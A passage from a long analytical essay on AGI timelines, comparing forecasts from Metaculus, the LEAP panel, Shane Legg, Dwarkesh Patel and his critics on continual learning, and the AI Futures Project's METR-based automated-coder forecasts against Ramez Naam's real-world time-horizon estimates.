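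| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on sentences where the reader must work out what a word such as "it" refers to | Average 90% on a broad test of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in each |
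| Mathematics or programming | Beat 75% of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Put together a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

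Metaculus can settle a question after a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developer that its system can pass the tests, or a vote by a small committee. Brockman's remark that OpenAI had reached AGI isn't enough, because the developer has to say that its system can pass these particular tests.

In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median date of 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The first date seems late, since models that solve research-level mathematics shouldn't have trouble with a school exam. The remaining obstacle may be the Turing test, because companies have little commercial reason to build a chatbot that convinces judges it is human. If so, the forecast partly reflects when someone will choose to run the tests on a single system, which makes it a weaker estimate of when a system could pass them.

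The change in the first date is also misleading, because the median moved later even though forecasters had come to expect the event sooner than their old forecast implied. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* moved from November 2027 in September 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026. But the 2025 forecast had put a 25% chance on dates before mid-December of that year, and nothing had happened by then to settle the question. Removing that quarter and leaving the rest unchanged moves the old forecast's median to the date by which it had originally reached 62.5%. That date is somewhere around 2029 or 2030, later than the July 2026 median.

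In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours criticises the harder definition as both too strict and too loose. It's too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI. A system that could run an insurance company's back office wouldn't qualify until a robot could handle the small parts of a model car. It's too loose because none of its four tests involves pursuing a goal for weeks or having a new scientific idea, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

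Different groups of forecasters also disagree when the question sets a specific test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risks, which Rose Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Thirty-three superforecasters answered a question on AGI with the same definition as Metaculus, and their median was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, which would help explain why its dates are earlier. The superforecasters also answered before ChatGPT came out, and many people have moved their forecasts earlier since then.

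### LEAP: better than nine out of ten professionals

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI. The results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), are easy to misquote because the definition of AGI is long.

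A commercially available system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", measured against human performance in 2025. It must do so in every sector of the economy, and on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" in each job. It must cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" to run.

The word "every" is the hardest part of the definition to meet. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers, but only 80% of speech therapists, wouldn't be AGI. The cost limit is looser than AI Impacts', which requires the machine to be cheaper than a person, but it still excludes some impressive results, such as GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run in ARC Prize's games, which cost about 26 times as much per game as the human players' basic pay.

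A footnote on the institute's page defines the event differently, as a commercial system outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is harder to meet because the system has to beat the best person, not just most professionals, but easier because it can fail at a few occupations. The institute says it gave the panel the longer definition, so the forecast is best read with that one.

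The institute also asked panellists for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, rather than asking directly about its arrival. A panellist who expects the technology in 2045 might give 2050 if she thinks her colleagues will take five years to accept it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against reading answers to LEAP's questions about what panellists will say as ordinary probabilities. One defence of such questions, on the same page, is that people often answer more honestly about what others think than about their own views.

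### Working out the condition

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It's tempting to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. To include it, one multiplies each chance by 80%:

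| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is probably in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 was about 40%.

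This arithmetic would be exact for one person but is only approximate for a group. Suppose a panel has three members. The first is certain that AGI will come this century, but expects it around 2060 and gives it a 35% chance by 2050. The second gives it an 80% chance this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance of coming by 2050, which makes 40%. The third gives it a 40% chance this century and, if it comes, an 80% chance of coming by 2050, which makes 32%. The group's median chance for this century is 80%, and its median date if AGI comes is 2050, so the arithmetic gives 80% × 50% = 40% by 2050. But the median of the members' own chances by 2050 is 35%. Measuring the error for LEAP would require the individual answers.

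The panel gave a late date for AGI but still expected a lot from AI. On average, the experts gave a 70% chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity by 2040. They also thought it as likely as not that by 2030 a model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Most of them evidently think AI could transform the economy while remaining worse than the best professionals at some kinds of work.

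When AGI is defined more loosely, some researchers say it already exists. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of those surveyed, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years.

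The comparison with LEAP can't show how much of the difference comes from replacing "every" with "a wide range", because Cybernews surveyed a small sample five months later, after GPT-6 Astra had come out.

### Shane Legg's minimal AGI

Shane Legg, the Google DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, forecasts an easier milestone than LEAP's. He gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, a report on an interview from December 2025. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people can typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would cover everything human minds can achieve, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

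His minimal version is still hard to meet. The system must first pass tests of all the typical mental tasks. Teams of people then get full access to it and search for weaknesses, and it qualifies only if they find none after months of trying. Today's models would fail because their abilities are so uneven. If a model can prove a theorem but gets a family's holiday bookings wrong, a team would find that weakness within days. In September 2026, after Brockman and Huang made their announcements, Legg called it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028.

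He has given the same date for 15 years. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) traces it to a 2011 post on his blog. The post gave the date for AGI, without the word "minimal", and assumed that nothing "crazy", such as a nuclear war, would happen. "Minimal AGI" may describe the same event, because in 2023 he was already talking about a wide set of tests in which the system had no gaps. But if he has lowered the standard, keeping the date means he now expects slower progress than he did in 2011.

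Demis Hassabis, who runs the same company, has changed his date several times. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, in May 2026 he suggested around 2030, and by October he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His date now almost matches Legg's, but his standard seems to be higher, since he has suggested testing AGI by whether it could come up with general relativity. If he means something closer to Legg's full AGI, the two men disagree by several years. Hassabis has also admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, so his dates may not all be careful forecasts.

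A slogan such as "AGI 2027" is less useful than any of these forecasts because it doesn't define AGI. Its author can point to an impressive chatbot in 2027 and claim success, and critics can reject that claim no matter what the chatbot can do.

Differences in definition explain only part of the 22 years between Legg's 2028 and LEAP's 2050. Legg estimates that moving from minimal to full AGI adds three to six years, which gives 2031 to 2034. LEAP's definition is probably easier to meet than full AGI, because it requires a composer better than nine out of ten professionals, not one as good as Beethoven. Yet the panel's answers imply less than a 20% chance by 2034. The cost limit and the need for the panel to agree may explain some of the remaining gap, but they are unlikely to account for 16 years or more. Legg and the typical LEAP expert must also disagree about how quickly AI will lose its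 remaining weaknesses.

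## Dwarkesh Patel and his critics: must AI learn on the job before AGI?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks language models' inability to get better at a job by doing it will outlast many of their other weaknesses. In June 2025 he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours using them to build tools for his show, such as ones to tidy transcripts or pick clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and found no way to coach them to improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing what he and his audience liked.

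His argument has three premises:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they improve over months, as they practise, get feedback and learn how the place works.
2. Language models can't do this. Whatever they pick up in a session disappears when it ends, and written notes preserve too little of it.
3. Nobody has an obvious way to add such learning to current models within the next few years.

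Patel concluded that AI wouldn't replace most office workers in those years. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stopped, companies could automate such jobs within five years by collecting data on each task.

Whether this conclusion also applies to AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Patel later suggested that AGI should be able to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and a system that does whole jobs has to learn whatever those jobs require. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard does not require this.

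### Taxes by 2028, a trained colleague by 2032

Patel would bet at even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices. He would make the same bet that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. For instance, an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

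Patel didn't base the second date on any particular method. He pointed out that seven years is a long time in AI, since seven years earlier OpenAI had only just released the first GPT. He also thought the yearly chance of AGI would fall after 2030, because companies can't keep quadrupling the computing power they use for training every year. If the problem isn't solved this decade, solving it could therefore take much longer.

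Patel, whom people often count among the sceptics, gives a date of 2032. That is 18 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median of 2050, and even that median assumes that AGI comes this century. He also expects the effects to be enormous, because copies of a model could pool what they learn. If one copy learned to handle insurance claims and another learned to draft contracts, each could soon do both tasks.

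### How much of a job takes months to learn

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher there said that a model could easily learn to classify the images. Patel thinks this misses the point because it wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task, while a new lab assistant could learn both from a few corrections.

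Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered programming as a counterexample when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He said some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code, and few complained that Claude lacked a year's experience at the company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself is a record of earlier work. Amodei answered that if a model can start work after reading the code, reading has replaced the months a new employee would need.

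Both points seem right, so the premise depends on how much of a job's knowledge someone has written down. A wedding planner may know which florist turns up late and which mothers need a phone call the night before. None of that is in her files, though she could write some of it down if she had a reason to.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Patel's June essay that other limits usually hold AI back before the inability to learn on the job does. In software engineering, he wrote, models couldn't match a person who had three hours, typically because they were confused or bad at working independently. Learning an office's habits won't make someone good at a job if they can't do its basic tasks. But this objection weakens as models improve, because a model that does the basic tasks well has more to gain from learning the rest.

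Patel also argues from how slowly companies have adopted AI. He thinks adoption is slow because it is hard to get ordinary work out of models that don't learn, while Amodei blames the time managers take to approve a purchase and explain it to thousands of employees. Patel replies that companies hire strangers all the time, and that an AI that worked like a person would be easier to bring in because it could read a firm's files in minutes. That is a good answer to the claim that companies are merely slow. But firms also know how to supervise an employee and whom to blame for her mistakes, so some delay would remain even if the AI were equally capable.

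A firm could test the premise by giving capable newcomers complete records of a job and comparing their work with that of experienced staff after a few days and again after six months. Practice would matter less than Patel thinks if the newcomers caught up within days, but if they needed months even with the records, reading couldn't fully replace it.

### What notes and long contexts leave out

Patel compares writing notes for a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher then writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played a saxophone either. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

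The comparison understates how useful notes are, because a model is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a different band every night than a beginner. Good notes would get her through the songs, though she might not know how long that night's singer likes to hold the last line.

Patel's own experience is better evidence. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are poor for about four paragraphs and improve once it has seen how he rewrites them, but the improvement is gone in the next session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises long sessions to save space, and it often undid improvements to the code because the summary had left out the reasons for them.

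Amodei thinks longer contexts could solve much of this. He describes in-context learning as real learning, though somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than a person's learning on the job. He estimates that a million tokens can hold days of human learning. If a million tokens covered one working week, six months would take about 26 million. The longest context windows held around 2 million in early 2026, according to Transformer. Amodei called the remaining work engineering rather than research. When Patel said that models get worse as the context grows, Amodei replied that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than its users need.

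The *CL-bench* results suggested that a longer context window doesn't guarantee that a model will use the contents well. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written in July 2026 or later, found that memory made of text files was still clumsy. For example, Claude might answer a question about fruit flies and then explain how it related to the user's job search.

By June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel accepted that context might eventually hold six months of work. He objected that people don't learn by keeping an ever-growing record. They compress their experience, which helps them apply it to new cases. Lessons that stay in one context also don't help the model's other users, even though AI companies already use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for customers.

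Greenblatt disagrees that people and models learn in fundamentally different ways. He says people learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models need many more examples and are worse at judging their own work, but developers are improving both. If he is right, we should expect models to need fewer and fewer corrections, rather than expect a single breakthrough.

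Patel could test the premise on his own show. A newly hired editor and an AI agent that keeps notes would each work for six months, and he would then choose between their edits without knowing which of them had made each one. As in RADAR's test, he should also run the agent without what it had learned, by deleting its notes.

### Whether a remedy is close

In December 2025, Patel added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay for huge numbers of practice tasks that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel wrote that this would be pointless if a human-like learner were close, because such a learner could pick up Excel at work. He argued that if such a learner isn't close, AGI isn't either.

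This shows less than Patel suggests. Suppose a company spends $10 million on teaching a model to use accounting software and earns the money back within a year. That makes sense even if the company expects a human-like learner in three years. It also makes sense to teach widely used skills once instead of separately for every customer, as Patel concedes for browsers and other common tools. The spending is evidence against a human-like learner arriving within months, but only weak evidence against one arriving by 2029.

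Several people expect a solution sooner than Patel does. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be less difficult than it seems, and in February 2026 he saw "a good chance" of solving it within a year or two. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* cites recent research on updating weights to argue that a solution may be closer than commonly assumed. But the weight-updating experiments described earlier were small, and forgetting remained a problem in several of them.

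#### Letting AI find the answer

A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, responded to Patel's June essay by saying he agreed with almost everything except Patel's view of how fast research would go. He saw a 50% chance that AI would learn the way humans do by the end of 2028. He expected AI to take over programming and then the rest of AI research, after which an invention that would otherwise come in 2032 could arrive within months.

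Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models made work 15 to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If a remedy needed six more years of research at the old pace, a steady 20% speed-up would bring it forward by only one year. To finish in three years, researchers would have to work twice as fast on average. The *AI 2027* forecast therefore depends on the speed-up continuing to grow quickly.

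Patel finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. The Navier–Stokes proof makes that less implausible than it was in 2025, because OpenAI's agents found the proof mainly by using contexts and shared notes. But software can check a proof in hours, while researchers have to train a model and test it over a long series of tasks to find out whether a new method lets it keep learning for months without forgetting.

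#### Practice that can't be repeated

Another possible remedy is for a model to set its own exercises. If a user says that a report is too vague, the model could invent a thousand similar reports, practise on them and update its weights. Patel considered this in June 2025 and thought it sounded very hard. A year later he gave a more specific reason, which he calls "grindability".

To improve quickly with current methods, a model needs to attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. This is easy in programming, where a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the code. It is harder with websites, because a shop such as Amazon will block a thousand agents that repeatedly try the same checkout, so developers have to build imitations of popular sites. Some situations, such as an election, can't be repeated at all, so a model can't try different speeches under the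 same conditions to learn which one wins.

Patel's point implies that AI may become able to learn on the job in some occupations years before others. A model might learn a firm's programming habits by practising on the firm's code, but it would have only one chance to learn how an important client reacts to a price rise.

To refute Patel's third premise convincingly, someone would have to show a system that meets Bing Liu's requirements for continual learning, including finding its own training data and problems. The system would have to do this in ordinary use, and its improvements would have to add up over several months. A better score after one round of training on data that researchers chose wouldn't be enough.

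### Why learning might not be enough

Patel thinks an AI that learned on the job could quickly become a superintelligence even if researchers made no further improvements to its algorithms. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, arguing that if AGI wasn't otherwise going to arrive between 2026 and 2028, adding continual learning wouldn't obviously change that.

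Nesov argues that learning to predict huge amounts of text gives a model broad but fairly shallow ability. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can then make it better than any person, but only at the skills it practises. He thinks AGI needs that level of skill across the broad range of abilities that text prediction gives, and that continual learning doesn't automatically provide this. For example, an AI assistant at a law firm might learn every partner's preferences in six months and still be unable to plan a difficult case.

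Nesov makes an exception for models that can set up their own reinforcement learning whenever they need a new skill. That is close to the self-made exercises that Patel doubts, so the two men agree about what would matter most. Nesov also expects continual learning to make AI more widely useful and attract money for larger training systems, which could bring AGI nearer after 2028.

His argument is compatible with Patel's claim that AI must learn on the job before it can do whole jobs. If both are right, human-like learning is necessary but not sufficient for AGI, which could come later than Patel's forecast of 2032.

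### Sutskever, Karpathy and Hassabis

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that learning is important and goes further. He told Patel in November 2025 that his company's model would learn from deployment. According to Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he plans a superintelligence that would resemble a gifted 15-year-old who still has to learn a profession. Companies would release it before it could do most jobs, and it would learn them at work. He expects such a learner in "5 to 20 years", or from about 2030 to 2045.

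Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, gave Patel an estimate of a decade that is often misreported as a forecast of AGI. Fortune (2025) wrote that he thought AGI was at least a decade away, and the interview's title, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, gives the same impression. But when Patel asked what would take a decade, Karpathy described agents that someone could employ like a member of staff or an intern. Current agents lacked continual learning, but they also weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well and had trouble with anything besides text. He based the estimate on about 15 years of watching predictions in AI and said it "just feels like a decade". He later posted that ten years would be an optimistic estimate for AGI, which isn't quite a forecast of when it will arrive.

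Within months, Karpathy was much more impressed by agents that write code. The Decoder reports that he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. These agents still had fixed weights, so their improvement supports Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses were holding programming agents back. It is weaker evidence about Karpathy's ten-year forecast, since an intern does more than write code.

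Demis Hassabis shows that someone can consider continual learning essential and still expect AGI soon. In April 2026 he listed it among the problems that researchers had to solve first, along with memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide. By October he expected AGI in two or three years, down from his earlier estimate of three to five. The report attributes part of his confidence to progress with agents and doesn't mention a solution to continual learning. He must expect a solution by 2028 or 2029, or have decided that AGI doesn't require a full one.

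Amodei's forecast is the easiest to compare with Patel's, because Patel asked him about nearly the same event. He asked when an AI with six months' experience would be as good as a human video editor with the same experience. Amodei's hunch was one to three years, or early 2027 to early 2029. Patel's forecast of 2032 is later partly because it covers all white-collar work, not just editing, but the two also disagree about how fast AI will progress. Within three years, at least one of them should have to change his view of when AI will match human editors.

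### Douglas's prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, gave an earlier date than any of these, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Zvi listed Douglas's predictions for the year among recent interviews in *AI #148*, a newsletter from around Christmas 2025.

As of December 2026, the public evidence is against him. Cursor updates its coding agent frequently, but the updates depend on rewards that its staff design. Qwen's edits to its own weights didn't build on one another. In August, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* was still describing what would change once continual learning worked, and Pathways AI found that agents still depended on text files to learn continually. None of these systems meets Liu's requirements.

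Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so he could still claim success by pointing to better memory files. A company might also have a working method that it hasn't released, though outsiders can't count a method they haven't seen. Amodei has suggested that leaving continual learning out could be one way to keep AI safe, which would give Anthropic a reason to hold such a method back.

Patel's prediction for the same year was more modest. He expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning. He thought this would be real progress, but that the human-level version would take another five to ten years. Cursor's updates come close to such a release, although the company calls them real-time reinforcement learning.

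Douglas's apparent miss is only weak evidence for Patel's view. Someone who expects a solution in 2028 would also have expected 2026 to end without one, so the year's results count against Douglas's date much more than against Amodei's or Hassabis's.

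## AI Futures and Ramez Naam: two measures of progress, two forecasts

Amodei's date for AI video editors was a hunch, and Karpathy said his own estimate "just feels like a decade". The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to calculate dates from measured trends. In November 2026 its forecasters concluded that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. That month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that such forecasts rely on tidy tests, and that in the everyday work of the companies that build it, AI can handle only much shorter tasks.

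### How METR measures a time horizon

Both sides use a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

To find a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. A stricter measure uses 80%.

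Suppose a model has even odds of completing a task that would take a person eight hours, and its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is two hours, though the model itself might finish these tasks in minutes.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several models:

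| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR's original estimate, for the years since 2019, was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies could increase the computing power they used for reinforcement learning very quickly while the amount was small, but can't keep doing so once it is a large share of their total.

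The latest points on the chart are also very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. Its ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at four months a doubling. Lee concludes that the recent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

### From a trend to an automated coder

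AI Futures uses such trends to forecast an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The company might still find its engineers useful, since the definition only compares losing all of them with losing the AI. The milestone also covers only programming, so a company could reach it and still need people to decide which experiments are worth running.

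One way to forecast when an automated coder will arrive is to guess how long a task it must be able to complete, then extend METR's trend to that length. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the required length from three working years to one, at an 80% success rate. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length is required, or whether reaching any particular length would be enough.

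They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 to get the extra speed, which they assume doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

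Raising the target from 20 to 32 would delay the date by less than four months. The date depends much more on the estimate of today's speed-up. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest believable figure. With that starting point, the extra speed has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which moves the date to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement based on several sources, including a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4. He expects such answers to be too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

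The forecasters' other method is to estimate how much a leading AI company would be earning when it had just built an automated coder, then work out when revenue will reach that level. If that level is ten times today's revenue and revenue grows sixfold each year, it will take about 15 months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, and at that rate it would take two years. Revenue is an indirect measure, because a company can also earn more by giving its customers a larger share of its chips.

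Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because he chose the settings for each method by judgement. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede they may have favoured settings that fitted their existing beliefs.

### What the forecasters expect in 2027

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier. Its November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), focuses on two more demanding milestones.

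| Milestone | When AI reaches it | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April), slightly earlier in August |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 (November) |
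| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 (November) |

The date for the researcher is earlier than the coder's only because the forecasters changed their minds between April and November. An AI that could replace a company's researchers could presumably program, so they must now expect an automated coder by 2027 too. Before November, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030.

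All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That is a substantial assumption, since Amodei and others are calling for a slower pace. Without it, the forecasters would have to give lower chances for 2027 than those in the table.

When the forecasters write "AGI" in their charts, they mean top-expert-dominating AI. Superintelligence usually means something at least as capable, and headlines tend to mention only superintelligence. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), in Defense One, has a headline about superintelligent AI arriving as soon as next year. A reader could easily take AI Futures' date for an automated researcher as support for that headline, or its date for an automated coder as a date for AGI. The forecasters had already published a post in January to correct misunderstandings in the press. According to Longterm Wiki, they also changed the default settings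 of their online model from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion.

Different definitions can't explain the gap between AI Futures and the LEAP panel. Top-expert-dominating AI is harder to build than LEAP's version of AGI, which only has to beat nine out of ten professionals. Yet AI Futures gives top-expert-dominating AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, while the median LEAP expert forecast AGI in 2050. The panel answered in spring, before most of the evidence that changed AI Futures' forecast was available, but the two groups must also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

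### Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly data for January to July on how often AI succeeded at research tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, covering only one period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In November OpenAI published a longer series that used a revised method.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) uses these data to estimate that the 80% horizon for real work is 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He then estimates the 80% horizons the same companies' models would have on METR's test, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The test horizons are about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as for real work, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long.

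OpenAI's own figure is lower than 16 minutes. Naam raised it to allow for researchers who gave the AI ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for faults in the tools it used. Such problems can have a surprisingly large effect on an 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of the requests given to the model with a two-hour 80% horizon are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it must now succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1. It achieves those odds only on tasks of up to 30 minutes, so its horizon falls by three-quarters although the model is no less capable. If 20% or more of the requests were impossible, it would have no meaningful 80% horizon, however short the tasks.

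Some adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the result depends heavily on how many failures Naam attributes to bad requests. Adjusting too much would also leave out a real difficulty of the work, because a good employee asks what an ambiguous request means.

Naam also writes that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, though, since the horizon would double only once at the forecasters' own pace.

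### Different tasks, timed differently

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains much of what separates METR's test from office work. The test's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, so that the model and the people METR times have the same information. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

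Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's timed workers. If the company data use experts' times and the full factor of ten applies, a nine-hour task on METR's scale would take an expert a little under an hour. The gap would shrink from 33 times to 3.3 at OpenAI and from 41 times to 4.1 at Google. That would explain most of the gap even if METR's measurements are correct, although ten is the top of the estimated range.

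The remaining factor is close to an earlier estimate by the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the group judged that AI's horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's test, and that this difference wasn't growing rapidly. That contradicts Naam's view that the gap is widening. But Redwood's figures are for 50% success, where bad requests have less effect, so they don't refute his 80% figures.

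For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, Redwood put the horizon much higher, at around 20 times METR's figure. A single horizon therefore can't describe what a model can do. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's test might manage 200-hour tasks when software can check every step, but only three- to five-hour tasks in an AI company's ordinary work. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this pattern.

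How people choose tasks for AI can also hide its progress. Suppose that in June a researcher asks a model to make routine one-hour changes to her code, and it succeeds 80% of the time. By October she trusts it more, so she gives it harder one-hour problems that she would previously have kept for herself, and it again succeeds 80% of the time. The model has improved, but its success rate in the company's data hasn't changed. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks.

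Naam's figures still matter to a manager deciding whether to leave an AI alone with an afternoon's work, because she needs a measurement that includes vague instructions and faulty tools. Epoch AI made a related point when the best models had horizons of about an hour, noting that people still wrote their own emails even though most emails take less than an hour to write.

### The distance to a 2,000-hour task

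A working year is about 2,000 hours, the length AI Futures used in April. METR's 80% horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was 3 hours 6 minutes. (Naam's chart puts it at about four hours.) To get from there to 2,000 hours, the horizon has to become 645 times as long. Doubling nine times gives 512, so it takes a little more than nine doublings. In general:

doublings needed = log₂(2,000 hours ÷ current horizon)

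| Current 80% horizon | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each | At 12 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
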